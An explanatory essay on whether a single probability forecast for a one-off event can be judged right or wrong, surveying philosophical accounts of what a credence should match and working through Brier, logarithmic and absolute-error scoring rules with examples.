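# Whether a single probability for a one-off event can be right or wrong

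## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, from 0 to 100 percent, rather than simply predicting that it will or won't. Weather services, bookmakers, intelligence analysts and election modellers routinely issue such forecasts, many of them for events that happen only once, such as a particular presidential election, hurricane season or parliamentary vote. Anyone who doubts a stated probability for a die can keep rolling it, while a one-off event has only one result, and it is not obvious how to compare that result with a number like 30 percent. Philosophers, statisticians and psychologists disagree about whether such a number can be right or wrong. This disagreement matters in practice when people argue over whether an election forecaster made a mistake, or how to interpret a researcher's 10 percent probability of an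 AI-caused catastrophe.

Suppose three people each give a probability that a government will fall before the end of the year. A says 30 percent, B says 2 percent and C says 60 percent. The government falls in November. Was A wrong?

The government's fall did not refute A's forecast of 30 percent. An observation refutes a claim only if the claim ruled that observation out, and A ruled out nothing. The government's survival would have been just as compatible with 30 percent. The fall does not verify A's number either, since it is also compatible with 29 percent, B's 2 percent and C's 60 percent. *On Probability Leakage* (2012) gives the general rule for statistical models, which is that an event falsifies a model only if it was impossible according to the model, not just very unlikely. So a forecast can be strictly refuted only if it was 0 percent and the event happens, or 100 percent and the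 event does not. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community, made the same point in terms of betting when he told the *Edge Master Class 2015* that claiming 100 percent means offering infinite odds (Tetlock 2015).

This standard is very lenient. After Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, called all fifty states correctly in 2012, a reader asked AskPhilosophers (2013) whether he could still have been correct if every call had failed. Strictly speaking, he could, as long as he never gave a probability of 0 or 100 percent, because no outcome would then have contradicted him. Almost everyone would still have stopped trusting him, and they would have had good reasons, but strict refutation could not have been one of them.

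### Forecast, credence, outcome, accuracy

In this report, a *forecast* is a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date. An event is defined well enough if it passes what Tetlock calls the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future perfectly could answer the question yes or no without asking what it meant. "The government will fall by 31 December" comes close to passing, once the forecasters agree on whether a resignation counts. At Tetlock's class, the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that people kept asking him in what year computers would reach human-level intelligence, and said he refused to answer because the question was ill-formed. Vague wording about likelihood causes a similar problem. By Tetlock's account, people who have to put a number on "could" or "might" choose anything from about 10 to about 85 percent, so a columnist who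 warns that a war "could" break out has said nothing that can be checked.

A *credence* is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid 2018) describes the standard view that this number reflects the odds at which the person would be willing to bet. A forecast can differ from the forecaster's credence, because the forecaster may adjust the public number to look bold or to stay out of trouble. *Chance*, if it exists, is a probability that belongs to the world regardless of what anyone believes.

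The *outcome* is what happened. Statisticians code it as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The difficulty arises because a probability such as 0.3 can never equal either value. *Accuracy* is how close the stated probability came to the outcome. In everyday speech, "accurate" can also mean well founded or matching the true odds, but these are separate ideas and need separate words.

### How often people state such probabilities

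One-off probabilities are common, despite the philosophical trouble about them. Dawid collects examples, and the most familiar is the television forecaster who announces a 30 percent probability of rain tomorrow, a day that will happen only once. When Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a statement meant, some thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, and others that the number gave the amount of rain. Meteorologists usually mean that when weather conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten. That reading turns a statement about tomorrow into a statement about a group of days, which someone has to choose.

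The group is much harder to find for a government or a hunted man. In early 2011 American intelligence officers suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. In Tetlock's telling, President Obama's advisers put the probability at anything from 35 to 95 percent, with a median of about 75, and Obama replied that it sounded like a coin flip. Bin Laden was there, and after the raid Obama told *60 Minutes* that it had been "a 55/45 situation". Dawid asks whether events justified the 55 percent "in any sense", and the same question applies to the adviser who said 35. Strictly, these numbers were not forecasts, because bin Laden either was or was not in the compound while the advisers were speaking, and the uncertainty lay only in what they knew. But judging the numbers afterwards poses the same problem as it does for A, B and C.

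Tetlock thinks that if Obama's friends had given the same spread of numbers for a Duke University basketball game, Obama would have called it three to one on Duke rather than 50-50. He suggests that when the stakes are high, people often behave as if the only degrees of likelihood were yes, no and maybe.

### Reading "under 50" as "no"

The result is worse with only two degrees. Many people would say A was wrong, reasoning that 30 is less than 50, so A predicted that the government would survive, and it fell. This mistake is called the wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy, which *Wrong-Side-of-Maybe Fallacy, Load Theory, Luxury Beliefs, & More* (Brogan, 2022) credits to Tetlock.

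Professional commentators make it too. On 29 October 2012 Dylan Byers, a media blogger at Politico, wrote that if Mitt Romney beat Obama, it would be hard to see how people could keep their faith in Silver. Silver was then giving Romney a one in four chance, and had never given him more than 41 percent. Paul Raeburn replied at Knight Science Journalism by comparing the forecast to a weather forecast. He argued that if a meteorologist announces an 86 percent chance of rain and the day stays dry, nobody concludes that the forecasts are worthless, and it was still sensible to take an umbrella. After Donald Trump's victory, MPR News' *Nate Silver does a victory lap* (2016) said that Silver "was wrong", but acknowledged a few lines later that he had never said Trump couldn't win.

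This way of reading a forecast discards most of the information in the number. A's 30 and B's 2 both become "no", while 49 and 51 become opposites. Yet anyone insuring against the government's fall would pay far more if they believed A's figure than if they believed B's. A forecast of exactly 50 is neither a yes nor a no, which may be why two critics of the 2024 election forecasts accused the forecasters of having given up. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not "giving up"* (2025) answers that the National Weather Service is not giving up when it announces a 50 percent chance of rain. Even a perfect forecaster would sometimes be "wrong" by this rule. Someone who rightly gives 30 percent to each of ten unrelated events expects about three of them to happen, and the rule would count those three forecasts as wrong.

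People also easily mistake low probabilities for negligible ones. In October 2020, when his model gave Trump a 13 percent chance of re-election, Silver compared those odds on WNYC Studios' *Can We Trust the Polls?* to Russian roulette, where the loaded chamber comes up one time in six and few people would assume the gun won't fire.

MPR's defence was that ordinary people don't use numbers the way statisticians do, and there is evidence for this. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015), Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Ince report that people judge a forecast giving a team a 70 percent chance of winning to be more accurate than one giving it 30 percent, and the forecaster to be more trustworthy and thorough. But leaving draws aside, a 30 percent chance for one team is a 70 percent chance for the other, so these judgments depend partly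 on which team the forecaster names.

In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) told 248 Americans about two geologists predicting how far a flood would spread. One gave a 50 percent probability to a distance of 4 to 7 kilometres, and the other gave a 90 percent probability to a distance of 2 to 9. The forecasts are compatible, since widening the first range until it covers 90 percent can produce the second. When the water stopped outside the narrow range but within or at the edge of the wide one, participants rated the first geologist's correctness between 2.6 and 3.9 on a seven-point scale and the second's around 6. Yet the first forecast also implied a 50 percent probability that the water would stop outside the narrow range.

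*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reviews the cognitive research and concludes that people without advanced statistical training can understand probabilities, and that they make better decisions with them than with predictions that give no probability. This is compatible with the mistakes described above, because those all occur when people grade a forecast after the event, which is a different task from using a 30 percent chance of rain to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

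### Five things "the forecast was wrong" can mean

Byers's claim still made some sense, because a Romney victory would have counted against Silver's number to some degree and in some sense. But calling a probability "wrong" can express at least five different complaints, and people switch between them mid-argument.

1. *The number failed to match some fact.* On this view there was a correct probability for the government's fall, and A's 30 percent either equalled it or did not. The fact can't be the outcome itself, or every forecast other than 0 and 100 would be wrong automatically. What else it might be, a chance or a frequency or the weight of the evidence, is the subject of the next section.
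2. *The number scored badly.* Here the comparison is with the outcome, and it comes in degrees. The government fell, so C's 60 was closest, A's 30 came second and B's 2 was far off. Scoring rules, the formulas that turn these gaps into penalties, come after the question of matching.
3. *The outcome is evidence against the forecast.* This complaint needs a rival. A gave the fall half the probability that C gave it, but fifteen times what B gave it, so the same event counts mildly against A in one comparison and strongly for A in the other. How much one outcome can show is the third step.
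4. *The forecaster's record is poor.* The complaint is about A's other forecasts. Did the events to which A gave 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time? That is calibration, and it takes many forecasts to measure. What a good record implies about the single forecast in dispute is a further question, and gets its own treatment.
5. *The reasoning was bad.* A may have ignored a public announcement, or counted the same poll twice. A critic can make this complaint before anything has happened, and the outcome need not settle it. It comes last of the five, before the disputes over elections and AI.

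These can rank the same forecasts very differently. Suppose the forecasts are about a bag of 100 balls, 30 of them red, instead of the government, and someone will draw one ball at random. A has counted the balls and says 30 percent for red. B has an excellent record over hundreds of such draws, but today looked into the wrong bag and says 2 percent. C hasn't looked into any bag and says 60 percent because red is C's lucky colour. The ball is red. C gets the best score of the three, and the outcome favours C over A by two to one, although C's number didn't match the bag and C's reasoning was worthless. A scored worse than C despite reasoning well and matching the bag exactly. B has the best record of the three but got the worst score because of a careless mistake.

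The first complaint seems simple for the bag, because there are balls to count. There was nothing comparable to count for the government, and some writers deny that the complaint then makes sense. The strongest denial is in a letter of March 2000 in *Notes on a Paulian Idea*, a collection of correspondence on quantum theory. According to the letter, no probability prediction is valid or invalid for a Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, and the only requirement is that the numbers obey the rules of probability. A, B and C could all meet that requirement. Dawid also starts from personal belief and rejects "true" individual risks, but he tests forecasters' numbers against outcomes over many cases. If the two are badly out of line, others may discount the forecasters' next number.

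Strict frequentists, who define probability by long runs of repeated trials, hold that a probability implies nothing about any single trial. *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* objects that this would make probabilities useless. A patient considering a treatment with a known success rate has only one decision to make, and has to use that rate as the probability that the treatment will work in their own case.

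## What a probability would have to match to be correct

Anyone who simply believed that the government would fall turned out to be right in November, because the belief was true. A's 30 percent has no such obvious way of succeeding. In an unpublished paper, "A Puzzle about Degree of Belief", the philosopher Alan Hájek asked what makes a credence succeed, given that a belief succeeds by being true. Hájek and Lin (2017) observe in *A Tale of Two Epistemologies?* that a credence between 0 and 1 can be more or less accurate, but can't be true in the way a belief can.

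People can have a credence without a matching belief about the chance. So although a belief that the chance of a fall is 30 percent would be true or false like any other, A may not have that belief. Hájek and Lin describe someone who is 70 percent confident that the chance of rain tomorrow is 1, and 30 percent confident that it is 0. Their credence in rain is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, although they are certain that the chance isn't 0.7. A could be in the same position if, for instance, A suspects that the prime minister has already decided whether to resign.

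Hájek's puzzle is about what could vindicate a credence of 30 percent, which is also a separate question from whether that credence was sensible. Van Fraassen's *Calibration* (1983) distinguishes whether an attitude is reasonable from whether events vindicate it, using the example of a decision to spend an evening at the theatre. The reviews, the money and time available, and the alternatives determine whether the decision was reasonable, but its vindication depends on how good the play turns out to be and what the playgoer missed elsewhere that evening. Some philosophers have proposed that a credence must match the outcome, a frequency, the support of the evidence, or chance to be correct, while others deny that there is any correct number to match.

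### The outcome

The simplest candidate is the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Accuracy-based arguments for the Principal Principle* (2013) calls this Joyce's thesis, after the philosopher James Joyce. On this view, the ideal credences are those of an omniscient person, who gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood.

The case for matching a probability to the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, starts from the idea that a credence is an estimate. A host can sensibly expect 23.5 guests at a party, although the actual number will be whole, and the estimate is good if it is close to that number. A credence of 0.3 can likewise be an estimate of a quantity that will turn out to be 0 or 1. On this view, credence and belief have the same target, the truth, and nobody has to accept that the world contains probabilities as well as events.

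The view has an awkward consequence for the bag of 100 balls. If someone said 100 percent for red on a hunch and a red ball came out, that person had the ideal credence. A, who had counted the balls and said 30 percent, was bound to miss the ideal whichever ball came out. Defenders of the view accept this, but reply that people who don't know which ball will come out shouldn't try to hit the ideal by guessing, and that A could reasonably expect to be closer to the truth with 30 percent than with 100. Forecasts can therefore be compared by how close they come to the outcome, and scoring rules start from that comparison.

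### A frequency in a reference class

A frequency, unlike an outcome, can equal 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes a view on which a credence of 0.2 in a claim is correct if one-fifth of the claims like it are true. If a coin will be tossed 1,000 times and land heads on every third toss, then on this view the right credence in heads on the first toss is one-third. Insurers have good reason to match frequencies, because premiums based on the right frequency will cover the claims, whichever policyholders make them.

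To decide which claims count as "claims like it", someone has to choose a *reference class*, the set of cases similar enough to supply the frequency. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) gives the example of Alice, whose insurer wants the probability that she will die within a year. The insurer could use the death rate for people of her age, sex and blood pressure, or also take account of her weight, job or vaccinations, and each choice will generally give a different rate. Using everything known about Alice doesn't help, because it leaves too few people in the class to give a useful rate. In the extreme case the class contains only Alice, and the frequency is just the outcome again, 0 or 1.

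The same thing happens with governments. Suppose that 30 percent of minority governments fall within a year, but 60 percent of those that have just lost a budget vote do. If this government belongs to both groups, A's 30 percent and C's 60 percent each match a frequency. C's class isn't necessarily better for being narrower, since a still narrower one might bring the figure back down to 30 percent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of this standard treat the way claims are sorted into classes as part of each person's own outlook, subject to some rational constraints, and don't claim that there is a single correct way to do it. On their view, a number is correct only relative to a way of sorting.

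Some frequentists replace the actual frequency with the one that would emerge if there were more and more cases of the same kind. This helps when there are few actual cases, but for a forecast that a government will fall, it requires a fact about how often governments like that one would fall if there were endlessly many of them. Dawid discusses a similar proposal for the weather, which averages over imaginary repetitions of the Earth's entire past and future weather. He finds it closer to science fiction than to science, though he allows that picturing many possible futures can help people understand a probability.

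Dawid calls theories of this kind "groupist", because they treat probability as a property of a group and then try to apply it to the individual. "Individualist" theories start from a probability for the single case and work out what it implies for groups. If a forecaster gives each of 200 days its own probability of rain, the average of those numbers predicts the fraction of the days that will be wet, which anyone can check. Dawid concludes that there is no entirely satisfactory way to get from group to individual. Going from individual to group seems to lead to essentially unique probabilities, but only relative to a stated body of information, and they usually can't be computed. Roth and colleagues add that the uniqueness Dawid proved holds only in the limit, so two forecasters who pass all the relevant tests may still disagree substantially on any finite set of cases.

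### The support that the evidence gives

If the right number depends on a body of information, perhaps a credence is correct when it equals the degree to which the evidence supports the claim. The economist John Maynard Keynes defended a view of this kind. According to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, Keynes held that someone who fully believes the evidence can be "objectively right" to believe a conclusion to a particular degree, and that anyone who believed it to a different degree in similar circumstances would be wrong.

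This standard works for questions whose answer is already fixed, such as whether bin Laden was in the compound, because the intelligence could still have supported an intermediate probability. It also explains why 30 percent is right for someone who knows only that 30 of the 100 balls are red, whichever ball is drawn. But it is hard to say what number the evidence supports when there are no known proportions to go by. Ramsey objected that he couldn't perceive the logical relations Keynes described, and suspected that others couldn't either, since they agreed so little about them. If Obama's advisers had all studied the same intelligence and still disagreed so widely, Keynes's theory would imply that most of them were wrong, without giving them a way to find out which.

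Konek's *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability* describes a case in which a sensible person knowingly fails to match the evidence. Amy is waiting for a package. A reliable mathematician has told her that it arrived if and only if a certain mathematical proposition is true, and she can't tell whether the proposition is true. A perfect reasoner would work it out, so Amy knows that her evidence supports a probability of either 0 or 1. Then a receptionist at the post office tells her that the package has probably arrived. Amy can reasonably settle on a middling credence, even though she is certain that her evidence doesn't support it.

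Suppose someone tells A that 60 of the balls are red when only 30 are. A's evidence then supports a probability of about 60 percent, and A would be reasonable to give that number, but most people would still want to say it was wrong. In terms of van Fraassen's distinction, fitting the evidence looks more like having good reasons for a belief than like the belief being true.

### Chance

Hájek's own answer is that chance is to credence as truth is to belief. On this view, A's forecast was correct if the chance of the government's fall was 30 percent when A made it. Chance can lie between 0 and 100 percent, unlike the outcome, and it doesn't depend on what A knew, as the support of the evidence does. If the chance was 30 percent, a forecast of 100 percent was wrong even if the government fell.

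The view also explains why people should follow chances when they know them, a rule philosophers call the Principal Principle, after a 1980 paper by David Lewis. Roughly, someone who knows that an event has a 40 percent chance, and has no other relevant information, should be 40 percent confident that it will happen. Cariani (2016), in *Chance, Credence and Circles*, imagines that Diana is about to take a three-point shot. Steph is certain that its chance of going in is 0.4, but is 90 percent confident that it will. Steph's mistake is hard to identify if the target is the outcome, because 0.9 will be closer than 0.4 if the ball goes in. If the target is the chance, Steph's confidence is already off by 0.5 before Diana shoots. Pettigrew, in *Accuracy, Chance, and the Principal Principle*, proves more generally that for any set of credences that breaks the rules of probability or a version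 of Lewis's principle, some set that obeys both is closer to the chances, whatever the chances are.

Pettigrew nevertheless came to reject chance as the target. According to Cariani, he did so because chances, on almost every theory of them, are "information-losing summaries of the truths". The statement that 30 of the 100 balls are red, for instance, leaves out which ball someone will draw. It is unclear why credences that aim at the truth should aim at a summary that omits part of it. Pettigrew keeps the outcome as the target and faults Steph because 0.4 has better expected accuracy than 0.9 according to every chance that Steph's evidence leaves open. Cariani replies that this argument assumes people should defer to chances when comparing credences, which is close to what Pettigrew wanted to prove.

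Chance also depends on time. Konek notes that most accounts give every past event a chance of 0 or 1, so the chance that bin Laden was in the compound was already 0 or 1 when Obama and his advisers estimated it. A's government hadn't yet fallen when A spoke, so its chance of falling may have been between 0 and 1. But if the world is deterministic, and chance means what the laws of nature and the present state of the world leave open, that chance was always 0 or 1 too, and judging A's probability by the chance is the same as judging it by the outcome. Some philosophers avoid this by tying chances to patterns in actual events, which can exist in a deterministic world, but then they have to say which patterns determine a particular government's chance of falling. That raises much of the same difficulty as choosing a reference class.

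### De Finetti and Ramsey

Bruno de Finetti, the Italian statistician who did much to develop the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, denied that there was a correct number to find. In the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974), he wrote that probability does not exist, meaning that it is a person's degree of belief and not a property of the event. In his view, A, B and C have three opinions about the government, and none of them has found or missed its real probability of falling. The rules of probability require only *coherence*, which means that each person's numbers must fit together. If A says 30 percent for the fall, A must say 70 percent for survival. Someone whose numbers don't fit together will consider a set of bets fair even though it is certain to lose money overall.

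Forecasters can still aim at the outcome. Konek explains that de Finetti treated a proposition as a quantity that equals 1 if true and 0 if false, so a credence can be an estimate of that quantity, much like the host's estimate of the number of guests. De Finetti could therefore agree that B's 2 percent was further from the outcome than A's 30 percent, while denying that either had misjudged a hidden probability.

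Coherence alone rules out very little. Hájek and Lin point out that people can be perfectly coherent while being highly confident that they are brains in vats. Ramsey, who also started from personal belief, proposed a more demanding test, which judges the habit by which a person forms opinions. Suppose that whenever someone sees a yellow toadstool, they believe to the same degree that it is unwholesome. Ramsey reasoned that the best degree of belief is the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome.

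This proposal uses frequencies again, but the forecaster's way of thinking selects the cases. If A gives 30 percent to every minority government, the number to compare with 30 percent is the share of minority governments that fall. But a habit can match its frequency while ignoring useful information, as when someone judging yellow toadstools never notices that the dangerous ones have a distinctive smell. It is also often unclear which habit a forecaster followed. A may have been thinking about minority governments in general or about this prime minister in particular, and only the first gives many cases to count.

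### Whether anyone can know a probability

The philosopher Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a probabilistic opinion can succeed in a different way, by amounting to knowledge. On her account, a person with 0.6 credence that Jones smokes fully believes that it is 0.6 likely that Jones smokes. Moss represents the content of such a belief as a set of probability assignments, as Schimmelpfennig explains in *Probabilistic Truth, Relativism, and Objective Chance* (2023). "Jones probably smokes", for example, corresponds to the set of all assignments that give more than 0.5 to Jones's smoking.

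Konek explains the appeal of this view with a simpler version of Amy's story, without the mathematician. The receptionist checks the driver's itinerary and says that the package probably arrived this morning. It seems natural to say that Amy now knows that it probably arrived. But she doesn't know that it arrived, and she hasn't learned that there is a fairly high chance that it arrived. The morning is over, so the chance is now 0 or 1, and if she knew that it was fairly high, she could conclude that it was 1 and that the package had arrived. Moss's explanation is that what Amy knows is itself probabilistic.

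Moss also argues from luck. In a case that Konek adapts, Mary sees a man slumped in a chair by the fire and whispers to her daughter that Daddy is probably sleeping. The man is her husband's brother, but her husband happens to be asleep in another chair, out of view. Mary's high credence is reasonable, but it is accurate only by luck. Philosophers have long said that a belief true by luck in this way isn't knowledge, and Moss says the same about Mary's credence.

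The obvious objection is that people can only know what is true. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* argues that credences are never true or false, only more or less accurate, citing how people talk. Suppose a criminal in Paris says, "It's unlikely that James Bond is in London," and an eavesdropper who can see Bond in London replies, "No it's not." That reply sounds fine, but it would sound odd if the criminal had said it was 0.1 likely that Bond was in London. "That's inaccurate" would then be a natural reply.

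The same critic argues against Moss from her own statements. Moss accepts that if Jones doesn't smoke, then it isn't at least 0.6 likely that Jones smokes. By the same reasoning, if Jones does smoke, it isn't at most 0.6 likely that she does. Jones either smokes or doesn't, so it can't be exactly 0.6 likely that she smokes, and the same argument rules out any other number between 0 and 1. Moss replies that "likely" changes meaning during the argument. The two conditionals concern how likely it is on the supposition that Jones smokes, or that she doesn't, while the conclusion concerns how likely it is without either supposition. The critic, who describes the piece as unfinished, restates the argument as a proof by cases and finds no reply that fits Moss's other commitments. Someone who thinks that likelihood depends on evidence can answer the argument more easily by rejecting the conditionals,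 because if Jones secretly smokes, that alone doesn't change what anyone's evidence supports.

On Moss's own minimal account of truth for these contents, "It is 0.6 likely that Jones smokes" is true if and only if it is 0.6 likely that Jones smokes. Schimmelpfennig grants that this formally answers the objection, but it doesn't help A and C decide which of them had the right number. She considers a relativist reply, on which the truth of a probabilistic opinion depends on what the person assessing it knows. Thilo holds one of 1,000 tickets in a lottery with one winner, and believes that his ticket has probably lost. His belief is true for people who know only how the lottery works, because losing has a probability of 0.999 on their evidence, but it is false for someone who has seen his ticket win.

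Relativism lets probabilistic opinions be true, but it does not help A much. Before November, people whose evidence supported 30 percent could call A's forecast true. After the fall, anyone who had read the news would have to call it false, along with C's 60 percent and every other number below 100. Schimmelpfennig herself replaces this evidence-based version with one based on chances, because the evidence-based version gives the wrong verdicts in cases of luck like Mary's. Her account therefore works only if there are chances for such opinions to match.

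### Half the days secretly fixed

Roth and colleagues give an example in which outcomes reveal nothing about such chances. A forecaster who knows only the date must give a probability of rain. In one story, the probability of rain is one half every day. In the other, God picked a set of days at random before the start of time, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on all the others.

No weather record, however long, favours one story over the other, because any sequence of wet and dry days has the same probability in both. Take three days that turn out wet, wet and dry. In the first story, this sequence has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. In the second, it happens only if God picked the first two days and left out the third, which also has probability 1/8. But the chance of rain on each day differs between the stories. If a probability has to match that chance to be correct,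 someone who says 50 percent each morning is always right in the first story and never right in the second.

The other standards don't separate the two stories. A given record has the same outcomes in both, so each forecast is as close to them in one story as in the other. About half of all days are wet in both, and someone who has only the date and the past weather has evidence for 50 percent in both. The stories differ only in their chances, and no amount of outcome data can reveal that difference. So outcome data don't settle a unique probability for each day, and Roth and colleagues doubt that it is even meaningful to try to find one.

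Some numbers are still better than others. Only about half the days turn out wet, so someone who says 90 percent every day will soon be shown to be wrong. Even the claim that every day has probability one half can be refuted. Suppose a second forecaster has somehow seen part of God's list, and says 80 percent before most of the wet days and 20 percent before most of the dry ones. If the true probability were one half every day, nobody could expect to do better than by saying 50 percent, so the claim is refuted once the second forecaster has done better over enough new days to rule out luck. The second forecaster's numbers needn't be the true ones either, since a third forecaster might have seen more of the list. Roth and colleagues build on such comparisons to prove a theorem about how forecasters who disagree can come to agree. But these comparisons take many days, and A, B and C have only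 one government and one outcome to compare their numbers with.

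## Scoring one forecast once the outcome is known

One outcome is enough to measure how far A, B and C each were from what happened. The government fell, so the outcome is 1, and the gaps are 0.7 for A, 0.98 for B and 0.4 for C. The best-known scoring rule, the *Brier score*, squares the gap:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A's penalty is therefore (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If the government had survived, it would have been (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. The *logarithmic score* uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

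Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

A gave a probability of 0.3 to the government falling and 0.7 to it surviving, so A's penalty is −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it falls and −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if it survives. Under both rules, lower is better and a perfect forecast gets 0.

| Forecast of a fall | Brier, if it falls | Brier, if it survives | Log, if it falls | Log, if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
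| A: 30 percent | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| B: 2 percent | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| C: 60 percent | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

A forecast of 50 percent gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. A's forecast therefore scored worse than one that requires no knowledge of the government. It would have scored better if the government had survived, which A thought more likely.

The two rules differ most in how they treat near-certainty. If B had said 0.1 percent instead of 2, B's Brier score after the fall would have risen only from 0.96 to 0.998, because it can't exceed 1. B's logarithmic score would have risen from 3.91 to 6.91. At 0 percent, the logarithmic score would have been infinite, which fits Tetlock's remark that claiming certainty means offering infinite odds. The gap between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them.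 C gave the fall twice the probability that A did, so A's score is worse than C's by 0.69, the logarithm of 2.

### Why squared error rewards honesty and absolute error doesn't

The plain gap, or *absolute error*, is easier to understand than the squared gap. The gap is squared because of how forecasters respond once they know the scoring rule. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau, complained that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to analyse the weather. Forecasters might then announce something other than what they expected, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so.

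Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters can't expect to do better than by stating the probability they really hold, and *strictly proper* if they expect to do worse by stating any other (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes one line of algebra. Suppose a forecaster's credence in the fall is p, and the forecaster reports x. The forecaster expects a penalty of (1 − x)² with probability p, and of x² with probability 1 − p. The expected penalty is

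p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = x² − 2px + p = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the report. The term (x − p)² is never negative and is 0 only when x equals p, so the forecaster expects the lowest penalty by reporting p. If A's credence is 0.3, A expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30 percent, 0.22 for saying 40 percent and 0.30 for saying 0. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, because its expected penalty, −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x), has its only minimum at x = p.

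Under absolute error, a forecaster who has credence p and reports x expects a penalty of p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x, or p + (1 − 2p)x. For A this is 0.3 + 0.4x, which comes to 0.42 for an honest report of 30 percent and 0.30 for a report of 0. A would therefore do best by reporting that the government was certain to survive, and anyone with a credence above 0.5 would do best by reporting 100 percent. Absolute error gives forecasters a reason to round a credence of 30 percent down to "no" and one of 60 percent up to "yes".

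Brier illustrated his score with ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. His original formula adds the squared error for rain to the squared error for no rain, so with two categories it gives double the figures in the table above and runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart, and so gave the same probability every time, would have done best with 30 percent, scoring 0.42. Announcing "no rain" with certainty all ten times would have scored 0.60, despite being right seven times. The real forecaster, who varied the probability, scored 0.19. Some people at the Weather Bureau criticized the new score at first, and Brier attributed part of the criticism to their disappointment at how rarely forecasters could predict rain with much confidence.

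A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest only if they want a low expected penalty, and some would rather beat their rivals. A's forecast of 30 percent lies between B's 2 percent and C's 60 percent, so A can't come first, because C is closer if the government falls and B is closer if it survives. Yet by A's own credence, A has the lowest expected penalty, 0.21 against 0.29 for B and 0.30 for C. If only the winner got a prize, A would do better to say 1 percent, which would beat B and C if the government survived.

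### How much depends on the choice of rule

For a single yes-or-no event, every strictly proper rule ranks forecasters in the same order. A said 30 percent and C said 60. Under any such rule, someone who thinks the probability is 60 percent expects a lower penalty for saying 60 than for saying 30, and someone who thinks it is 30 percent expects the opposite. So neither number can do at least as well as the other in both outcomes, and each must get the lower penalty in one of them. The person who thinks a fall more likely prefers 60, so 60 must get the lower penalty if the government falls. The same argument works for any two numbers. Absolute error also ranks A, B and C in this order, so its fault is in what it encourages forecasters to say, not in how it ranks forecasts of a single yes-or-no event.

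The size of the penalties begins to matter when someone adds them up, for example to grade forecasts of many races in the 2026 midterms. Suppose two events both happen. A cautious forecaster gave each of them 30 percent, while a bolder one gave one 99 percent and the other 2 percent. The Brier penalties add up to 0.98 for the cautious forecaster and 0.96 for the bold one, so the bold one narrowly wins. The logarithmic penalties add up to 2.41 for the cautious forecaster and 3.92 for the bold one, so the cautious one wins easily, because the logarithmic rule penalizes the 2 percent forecast so heavily.

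The rules can disagree even about a single event if it has more than two possible outcomes. Suppose the Red, Green and Blue parties contest an election, and Red wins. Dora had given Red 50 percent, Green 50 and Blue 0. Emil had given Red 44 percent and each of the others 28. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for all three parties:

- Dora: 0.5² + 0.5² + 0² = 0.50
- Emil: 0.56² + 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.47

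Emil has the better Brier score, but Dora has the better logarithmic score, 0.69 to Emil's 0.82 (lower is better). The logarithmic score depends only on the probability each of them gave Red, while the Brier score also penalizes Dora for putting all her misplaced probability on Green. Both rules are strictly proper, so we can't use propriety to decide which is fairer.

Neither rule gives credit for a near miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes an example from the philosopher Graham Oddie about the flag of Suriname, which has one star. One person is certain that it has two stars, and another divides their credence equally between two and three. Oddie thinks the first person is closer to the truth, because two is closer to one than three is. Yet the first person gets the worse Brier score, 2 compared with 1.5.

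Statisticians have a strictly proper rule for numerical quantities that is consistent with Oddie's view here. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits it to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler. The rule scores cumulative probabilities, such as the probability of "two stars or fewer". Both people gave 0 to the true statement "one star or fewer", so each gets a penalty of 1. "Two stars or fewer" is also true. The person who was certain of two gave it 1 and gets no further penalty, while the other gave it 0.5 and gets another 0.25. Under a rule like this, an election forecaster's prediction of a number of seats scores better if it is out by one seat than by fifty.

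### Accuracy as the aim of credence

Philosophers have also used scoring rules to explain why credences should obey the rules of probability. The traditional argument is that someone whose credences break those rules can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara objected that losing money has nothing to do with whether someone's beliefs are true. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, tried to answer the objection by showing that credences that break the rules also represent the world badly.

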